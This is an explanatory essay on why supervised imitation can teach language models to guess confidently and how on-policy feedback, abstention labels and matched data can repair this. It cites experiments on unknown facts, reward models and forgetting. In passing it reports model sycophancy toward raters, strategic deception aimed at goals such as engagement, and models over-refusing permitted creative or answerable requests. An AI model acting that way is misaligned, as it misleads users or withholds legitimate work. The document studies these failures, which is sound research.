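# Why on-policy feedback can repair honesty failures that supervised imitation creates

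## Supervised imitation, on-policy training and honesty failures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text (pretraining), then adapt it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Post-training mostly combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce responses written by paid annotators or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

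Models trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on-policy feedback still state falsehoods confidently. Some researchers attribute part of this problem to SFT and expect feedback on the model's own answers to correct it. To judge that idea, we need to know what each method optimises and decide which errors count as dishonesty.

### Text generation as a policy

In RL theory a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply the idea to text. The state at step $t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens the model has written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The finished response is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

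$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $H$, the horizon, for the number of tokens.

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model opens an answer with the wrong year, it has to write its second sentence after that error, but a careful annotator's reference answer would not contain such an opening. So a model can become very good at predicting annotators' sentences without any practice at continuing its own.

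### The two objectives

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objectives side by side. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)$$

where the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds $N$ prompts $x^{(i)}$, each with a supplied response $y^{(i)}$. The loss falls as the model gives those responses more probability. Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning: record what an expert did, then learn to predict it. RL instead maximises

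$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model $\pi_0$. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

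The response $y$ comes from the dataset in the SFT formula and from the model itself in the RL formula. Both methods take the parameter change that makes $y$ more likely and multiply it by a number. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls this number the gradient coefficient. It is always 1 for SFT, but for RL it depends on the reward and can be zero or negative. The SFT loss does not depend on whether the model had any grounds for the sentence it is learning to produce.

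Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT is formally a special case of RL, in which the implied reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ when the model's own sample exactly matches the supplied response and zero otherwise. The two methods still differ in practice, because a model will almost never sample an annotator's paragraph word for word. The implied reward is largest for the supplied responses the model was least likely to produce, so SFT pushes hardest towards those responses, which can include facts the model never learned.

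For RL, a common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the model samples eight answers and the grader gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for anything else, the binary scheme that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. An "I don't know" among the eight also gets −0.58, exactly like a wrong answer.

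If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason plain GRPO struggled to teach honest abstention in its experiments. Plain SFT also struggled.

### Who wrote the text, and what signal comes with it

Zhao and colleagues separate two choices that "SFT versus RL" combines. One is the source of the text a model trains on, and the other is the form of the signal attached to that text. Training is on-policy when the current model generated the text, and off-policy otherwise. The signal might be a target token, a preference between two responses, a reward, or a teacher model's probabilities. Most combinations of source and signal are possible, and several have names.

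| Method | Who wrote the text | Signal attached to it | How often the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (behaviour cloning) | An annotator or another model | The supplied next token | Every token |
| Interactive imitation | The current model | What the expert would do next in that situation | Every step the expert labels |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher model's probabilities for the next token | Every token |
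| Preference tuning on stored data | Another source, or an earlier version of the model | Which of two responses a rater preferred | Once per pair |
| Online RL | The current model | A reward | Usually once per response |

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company that sells access to training tools, compares three training methods using chess. Online RL is like playing without a coach. You get feedback on your own moves, but only once per game, and it doesn't show which move lost. Imitating a stronger model's text is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. The idea descends from DAgger, the standard algorithm for interactive imitation.

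Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count responses from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, because the model has since changed. Scoring those responses again produces new feedback, but the text is still off-policy. Preference tuning on stored data is therefore closer to SFT than the terms "preference" and "reward" suggest.

*DeepSeekMath* reports a small experiment that comes close to varying one training choice at a time. The researchers took a model with 1.3 billion parameters, kept only its correct solutions to maths problems, and trained on those with the ordinary supervised loss. One arm used solutions sampled from the frozen SFT model, and the other used solutions sampled from the current model. The arms performed about equally at first, but the on-policy arm pulled clearly ahead later, once the current model had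 drifted away from the frozen one. GRPO, which also samples from the current model but makes wrong answers less likely instead of discarding them, did better still. Both the source of the solutions and the training signal seem to matter, though the experiment measured accuracy in mathematics and did not directly test honesty.

The same researchers found that RL on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model made the majority answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. RL had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. If honesty behaves the same way, reward can strengthen "I don't know" only in a model that already says it sometimes.

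### When a false answer is not a lie

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. It estimates a model's belief by asking neutral questions several times, and records "no belief" when the answers disagree. The model that gave three different birthdays in three attempts very likely had no belief about the date. If so, it neither lied nor held a false belief, but it still misled a user who had asked for an answer only if the model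 knew.

An honesty failure is an output that asserts something the model has no grounds to believe, or that hides or denies something it has grounds to believe. The three birthdays are honesty failures, but a model that repeats a misprinted date it read in many sources is merely inaccurate. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly does not count a wrong answer as deceptive without separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

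In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception broadly, as any output that systematically produces false beliefs, and then sort cases by cause. For example, a model could tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it for any of three reasons. It may lack the information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have seen mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue some goal that the falsehood serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call the first two causes behavioural and the third strategic. They expect changes to the training signal to help with behavioural deception, while strategic deception would also require work on the model's objectives. The argument about SFT and on-policy feedback concerns behavioural deception.

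Accuracy scores are a poor measure of honesty. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

### Four failures

Confident guessing is the birthday case: the model presents a guess in the same tone as a known fact.

Failing to abstain overlaps with it but can also occur on questions that don't depend on stored knowledge. Liu and colleagues gave models chains of equations about the prices of dishes, then deleted one equation so that the correct response was "Unknown". Two of the three small open models they tested did poorly at every level of difficulty, and the third failed once the chains grew long. Benchmarks test for this kind of failure less often than for fabrication. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabricated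 content, but only 18% test for omissions such as an unflagged gap in knowledge.

A model can make a false statement and then fail to admit the error. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name, for instance, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer Hillary Clinton, although in a separate conversation it could say correctly where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers like this, which the model could in principle recognise as wrong, and let the model continue writing after each one. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

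Yang and Jia argue that this is not lying, although it looks more like lying than the birthday does because the model has the right information. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. On the politician questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. The model seems to treat its answer as true when it gives it. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and shifting them the other way almost eliminated retraction. What a model "believes" evidently depends on when and how one measures it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes one attempt to train models directly to admit failures, through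 a second output that the grader judges only on honesty.

The fourth failure is sycophancy, or telling raters what they want to hear, and it comes from on-policy feedback itself. Much RL for language models takes its reward from human judgments. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews research finding that people prefer responses that agree with them. Raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, which are trained to imitate raters' judgments, learn this preference.

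Sycophancy may also be the failure to watch. Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study that rechecked known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, and the newest models hardly invented references any more, but sycophancy had grown.

### The claim and its possible mechanisms

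SFT cannot be the only cause of false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining alone produces errors, even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. That proof limits accuracy more than honesty, because a model can always decline to answer.

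The central claim is that SFT teaches a model to assert things without grounds, because it trains the model to produce other people's assertions whether or not the model has grounds for them. Feedback on the model's own answers can undo this because a reward, unlike a fixed reference answer, can depend on whether this particular model was right, wrong or abstaining. The RL researcher John Schulman made the best-known version of this argument. The argument assumes that models have some usable internal signal of their own uncertainty, which is supported by evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

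At least three separate mechanisms could make the claim true.

- The model learns to guess. When a supplied response states a fact the model does not know (an unknown example), the model learns to put something plausible in that position.
- Fine-tuning damages stored facts. The updates that teach new responses also disturb parameters that held old knowledge, and the model gets wrong what it used to get right.
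- Errors compound over a long output. SFT gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, so one slip leads into unfamiliar text, where further slips are more likely.

Compounding errors and guessing are distinguishable in practice. A birthday is only a few tokens long, so compounding errors are unlikely to explain a wrong one. Asking the pretrained model the same question before fine-tuning shows whether it lost the fact or never had it. Fixing compounding errors requires training on text the model itself wrote. Fixing guessing may require only targets that match what the model knows, which in principle could be used with an ordinary supervised loss.

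Yang and Jia used SFT to teach models to retract wrong answers and stand by right ones, and it worked on test questions similar to the training ones. Each training example began with an answer sampled from the model itself, so part of the text was the model's own even though the loss was supervised.

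## How training on unknown answers teaches a model to guess

John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, presented the guessing argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The technology news site The Decoder summarised it. Schulman described a pretrained network as a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If an annotator writes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi", the fact is already in the graph, so the model learns to look up facts and report them. If the question is instead about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that film was not in the pretraining data, the annotator's answer, "Solo", is true, but the model has nothing to look up. It can learn from the example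 to produce a plausible film title.

In the same month, Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) set out the argument at length. It applies only to requests that depend on what the model has stored, such as "What are common causes of flu?", not to summaries of a supplied text or creative writing. Trainers cannot see what the model has stored, so they cannot tell which demonstrations teach it to recall and which teach it to invent. Goldberg concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that developers must use RL, where invented answers mostly score badly. "Lie" is too strong, since a guessing model usually has no contrary belief. One reader replied that the supervised model hallucinated less than the RL-trained one in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, and asked for experiments.

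There was an earlier and more exact version. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considered a demonstrator who knows some fact $h$ that the model doesn't. The best the model can do is match the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over the possible values of $h$:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns it, and then acting as if that value had been observed. The output doesn't show that the value was drawn at random. A perfect imitator of people who know birthdays will therefore pick a likely-looking date and state it without hedging, as happened with Kalai's three wrong birthdays.

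### An example with numbers

If annotators write correct answers to 100 training questions and the pretrained model knows 60 of those answers, the rule "always answer" fits the form of all 100 demonstrations. The rule "answer only if you know" fits only 60, because it produces "I don't know" on the other 40, where the annotator wrote a name or a date.

SFT loss is lower for a model that guesses than for one that admits it doesn't know, so training pushes towards guessing. Suppose a guessing model gives the annotator's correct answer 5% probability on each of the 40 unknown questions. Its loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ per question, or about 120 in total. An equally ignorant but more honest model puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the same guesses in the same proportions. The correct answer now gets a probability of 0.0005, and the total loss is about 304.

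Now give both policies 1,000 new questions, of which 400 are unknown to the model, and assume that it answers the other 600 correctly.

| Policy | Demonstrations it fits | Correct answers | False answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 of 100 | 620 | 380 | 0 |
| Answer only if known | 60 of 100 | 600 | 0 | 400 |

Guessing buys 20 extra correct answers with 380 false ones, and a benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the guesser higher.

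Conversely, if annotators write "I don't know" for questions that the model could have answered, training teaches it to withhold what it knows. Gao gives an example with tools, in which an imitator that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator still uses the calculator as often as the demonstrator did. Gao considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it can mislead developers about what a model can do.

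Both errors can come from copying a stronger model. In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on text from OpenAI's GPT models. Goldberg pointed out that the two models have learned different facts, so the open model learns to invent answers when only GPT has learned the fact, and may learn to abstain when only the open model has. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted more hallucination in small models trained this way, such as Alpaca. Invented answers should be the more common error, since a stronger model has usually learned most of the facts that a weaker one has.

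### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

The argument assumes that the model generalises. If it only memorised "Solo" as the answer to one question, it would not start guessing on others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what models generalise from examples they could not have answered.

Their hypothesis was that a model reduces its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning a single "blind guess" for all of them:

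$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(g, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. The guess $g$ is a probability distribution over answers that doesn't depend on the question. Under SFT, the best guess $g^{*}$ is the distribution of target answers in $U$.

The cleanest test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on two datasets. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The second kept that spread for familiar questions, but the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions got less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four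 letters, while the second's moved towards an even split between B and C. Since each answer is a single letter, compounding errors can't explain the result.

On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the researchers compared three ways of labelling the same training data. When every label was the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions, the model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third dataset had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but placed at random, and the model trained on it abstained at a rate that did not depend on familiarity. This bears on Goldberg's warning about copied abstentions, because a student learns when to abstain only if the teacher's gaps in knowledge match its own.

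Kang and colleagues (2025) added supporting experiments on Mistral 7B, another open model, in the conference version of the paper.

The RL experiments complicate any simple contrast between imitation and on-policy feedback, because they show that a model trained entirely on its own text can still learn to guess. The researchers used PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to train models on their own answers. When the reward penalised "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, the models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, they abstained. How a model learns to respond to unfamiliar questions therefore depends on which responses the training signal favours, regardless of who wrote the text.

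### More accurate demonstrations, less accurate models

If the problem is a mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's knowledge, more accurate demonstrations could make the model worse. Lin, Gao and colleagues found this in *FLAME* (2024) when they trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports.

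The pretrained model scored 39.1 when shown a few examples in its prompt and 55.4 with access to a search system. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies it had written unaided and another on the more accurate ones it had written with search. The first copy scored 37.9 and the second 35.7. Both stated about 13.5 correct facts per biography, but the second stated 23.7 false ones, compared with 21.8 for the first.

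A gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is weak evidence by itself, but the companion experiment produced a much larger gap. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. When both responses in each pair were the model's own and the one with the higher FActScore won, the model's score rose to 41.6. When the search-assisted biography always won against the model's own, the score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false facts per biography.

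Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on general instructions with answers written by people. The pretrained model, prompted with a few examples, scored 53.1 on biographies, and the fine-tuned model scored 44.7. The fine-tuned model stated more correct facts (21.1 against 15.3) but about twice as many false ones (26.8 against 13.5). When they instead used the model's own samples as the targets for factual instructions and kept the human answers for everything else, the score rose to 49.5, recovering a little over half of the drop with no loss in instruction-following.

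Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied this remedy to Qwen 3 4B, a newer and much smaller model, and found no gain over ordinary SFT. The remedy scored 33.4 on biographies, against 34.1 for SFT, and both scored 74.4 on WildHalu, a test that asks about 500 varied real-world entities. They think this is because a base model's own text also contains inventions, and training on those may reinforce them. When they checked each claim in the model's text against Wikipedia and kept only the supported ones, the biography score rose to 39.9. A model's own text is only a rough guide to what it knows, so training on unchecked samples may achieve nothing.

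The same mismatch can make the reward in RL unreliable. Developers often use a reward model to score long answers, and Kang and colleagues showed that reward models also guess when statements are unfamiliar. A reward model rated unfamiliar statements as true, regardless of their content, if all the unfamiliar statements in its training data were true, and as false if they were all false.

A reward model trained on another model's writing will see many true claims that it can't verify, so it will learn to score unfamiliar claims highly. RL then rewards the policy for inventing things. Kang and colleagues avoided this with what they call a conservative reward model. They had Llama 2 7B write the responses, used FActScore to give +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each false one, and trained a reward model that started from the same pretrained Llama 2 7B. Both models therefore have the same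 gaps in knowledge. Claims that fell in those gaps were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

| Method (Llama 2 7B) | True facts, biographies | True facts, plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| RL, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Both RL runs started from the SFT model and used the same prompts. The model trained with the conservative reward stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. For the little-known show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The conservative-reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is correct except that the show wasn't a series of short films. This is fairly direct evidence that feedback on a model's own answers can repair a guessing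 habit after SFT, provided the source of the feedback doesn't reward what it can't check.

### What memorising unknown facts does

The best-known experiment on memorising unknown answers suggests that it can harm a model, although Goldberg thought it harmless, if not very useful. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) took factual questions built from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?", and sorted them by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of example questions, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

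- HighlyKnown: the most likely answer is right every time.
- MaybeKnown: the most likely answer is right some of the time.
- WeaklyKnown: the most likely answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown: the model never produces the right answer.

About 36% of the questions were labeled Unknown. The label seems accurate, since even models fine-tuned to convergence answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly.

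The researchers then built training sets of a fixed size with different shares of Unknown examples. The models learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them, and removing them beforehand made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on new questions had dropped. A linear fit across all the runs gave

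$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

with $R^2 = 0.86$. Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ count the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Swapping a tenth of the training set from learned Known examples to learned Unknown ones costs about 1.6 points.

Much of the loss was on facts the model had previously known well. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after full training. Schulman's argument doesn't quite predict this, because it concerns false answers to questions the model never could answer. Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reinterpret the effect as forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning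 Unknown examples also hurt accuracy on seven types of question kept out of training entirely, and they take this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of answering without grounds. The effect on those questions was less than half as large (a coefficient of −3.0 against −8.3), and accuracy alone can't show whether it came from such a habit or from damage to what the model knew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with invented people so they could control exactly what the model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers taught some of these people to Qwen2.5-1.5B through further pretraining and held others back as unknowns. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. When all the fine-tuning examples for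 one attribute were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test asked only about people the model had already learned. The harm also spread to real-world questions.

They updated every parameter, which answers an objection from one of Goldberg's readers. The reader suspected that the argument held only for light fine-tuning of the last layers, and that full fine-tuning would add the new fact to the model's knowledge.

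Dang and colleagues also qualify the earlier finding. The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether a type of question had any known examples left. A few unknown majors did modest harm among many known ones, but severe harm when they were the only majors in the training data. The models trained on unknowns also paid less attention to the person's name when producing the answer. This fits Kang's blind guess rather well, since a guess that doesn't depend on the question doesn't depend on the name in it. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and the accuracy.

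### Supervised data that follows the model's knowledge

Developers can estimate what a model knows by asking the pretrained model questions, as Gekhman and colleagues did. If they then change the training targets to match that estimate, ordinary SFT no longer favours guessing. This weakens Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use RL, which assumes that nobody knows what the model knows.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and replaced the answers to the Unknown half with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right, so it gave 57 false answers per 100 questions. The model trained on the relabelled set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36 correct answers, 22 false ones and 41 abstentions per 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues had reported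 a similar benefit in 2023 with a method called R-Tuning.

Early stopping therefore fixes less than the accuracy figures suggest. It preserved the facts the model already had, but the model still answered every question. Relabelling removed more than half of the false answers, but also about 7 correct ones per 100 questions. It also made the model robust to long training, with accuracy on the questions it answered still at 61.8% after 50 passes.

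Relabelling is harder for long answers, which mix known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues had a teacher model split each training answer into claims and write five questions about each one. The base model then answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. The teacher then rewrote the answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. This process kept about 79% of the claims that required knowledge.

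They also ran what is probably the most direct test of Schulman's argument so far. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in their answers, where the claims that required knowledge were all known to the model, half known, or all unknown.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Claims supported, when it answered |
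|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Training on a set where half the answers were unknown to the model was about as bad as training on one where all of them were, so cleaning up part of a dataset may achieve little. The experiment covers one base model and one dataset, and the answers in the three training sets differed somewhat in length.

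The full method reduced unsupported claims across the 500 biographies from roughly 9,000 under ordinary SFT to 2,000. Supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused to write 252 of the biographies. Nearly all of those were of people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about. The model was sometimes too cautious on other tasks. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, which didn't require factual knowledge.

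Models that answer questions about video can become overcautious in a similar way. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model trained to refuse questions a clip could not answer also refused 84.6% of the questions for which the clip held useful clues. Training the model to offer a guess, labeled as such, as a third option reduced that to 47.1%, and the model still refused over 92% of the unanswerable questions.

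Becker and colleagues compared SFT on matched data with further training on feedback, using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of post-training. In biographies, 30.7% of the official model's claims were supported after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL with automatically checked rewards. Becker and colleagues' own SFT on matched data, starting from the same base model, reached 47.3%. On WildHalu it reached 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the best official version. The official versions learned from different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that only RL can reduce unsupported claims.

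Matched SFT borrows from on-policy training. Annotators may write the text, but researchers decide what to keep by sampling the model and checking its answers. This takes a lot of computation, and Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 model outputs per question, or more than 15 million in total. The developers of Llama 3 still adopted the principle of aligning fine-tuning examples with what the model learned in pretraining.

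The estimate can also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes what a model knows and how well it can judge its own knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned seven open models on facts and asked them before and after whether they could answer questions correctly. They scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a more confident "yes" than one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance). Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the judgments got worse in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Some models began to doubt answers they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models moved towards overconfidence.

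To follow the instruction "answer only if you know", a model must be able to tell which questions it can answer. Ordinary factual SFT can apparently weaken that ability as well as train the model to ignore it. The damage was reversible without RL. A second round of supervised training, on whether the updated model could answer each question, raised Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The labels for that round had to come from the updated model's own answers, because the original model's answers no longer showed which questions the updated model could answer.

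## How fine-tuning disturbs facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning can also make a model wrong about things it used to get right, as happened when Gekhman's models memorised unknown answers. Kaplan and colleagues studied why in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count a wrong answer as a "hallucination" only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their experiments measure lost facts and don't directly measure guessing.

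### Known, unknown and held-out facts

The researchers used questions about which country a place is in, the name of a capital, and the language or country a creative work comes from. They sorted the questions with Gekhman's method, kept only the best-known and unknown ones, and made three sets.

- Known: 8,000 training questions the model could already answer reliably, which teach it the format.
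- Unknown: 8,000 training questions it could not answer at all.
- Held-out: questions it could answer reliably, which never appear in training.

The main model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It learned the format in the first pass or two through the data, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model began to memorise the unknown answers, and levelled off once it had learned them. A copy trained only on the Known set finished at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did no harm. Two larger models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

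Accuracy fell more on facts the model had recalled less reliably. On questions it had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

The results were different for the facts the model knew least well, which it never gave as its most likely answer but sometimes produced when sampled. Accuracy on these facts started at 15 to 17%. It was about 14% after training on the mixed data, but fell to 4 or 5% after training only on well-known facts. This complicates the advice to fine-tune only on what a model knows, because keeping only the best-known facts may protect those but make the ones it knows less well harder to recall.

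### Invented cities

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the loss: the model had learned to answer without grounds, it had run out of room for facts, or new facts interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they invented places and taught Qwen which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

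Fine-tuning on a million facts about places with name-like identifiers lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If limited capacity caused the losses, they should have been similar in both cases. The type of answer also made little difference, since a million facts with name-like identifiers lowered the score by 38 to 41 points whether the model learned to pair the places with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

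In a further test, the researchers varied how much the recombined names resembled real city names by replacing one or two pieces of each with random characters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, to measure how closely the untouched model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities. Then they taught separate copies of the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

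| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The ordering was visible before any fine-tuning, so developers could in principle estimate which new facts are likely to do damage.

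### A memory with overlapping keys

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as a single matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the model's internal representation of its name, and each possible answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The matrix stores every fact as a product of the two, and the score of an answer comes from applying the matrix to the subject's key:

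$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. Asked about Milan, the model applies $W$ to Milan's key and gives the country with the highest score. Now train it on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

$$\delta = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

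where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The first bracket raises the new answer and lowers what the model would otherwise have said. The second is the overlap between the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece pushes just as hard, but Milan's key barely overlaps with it.

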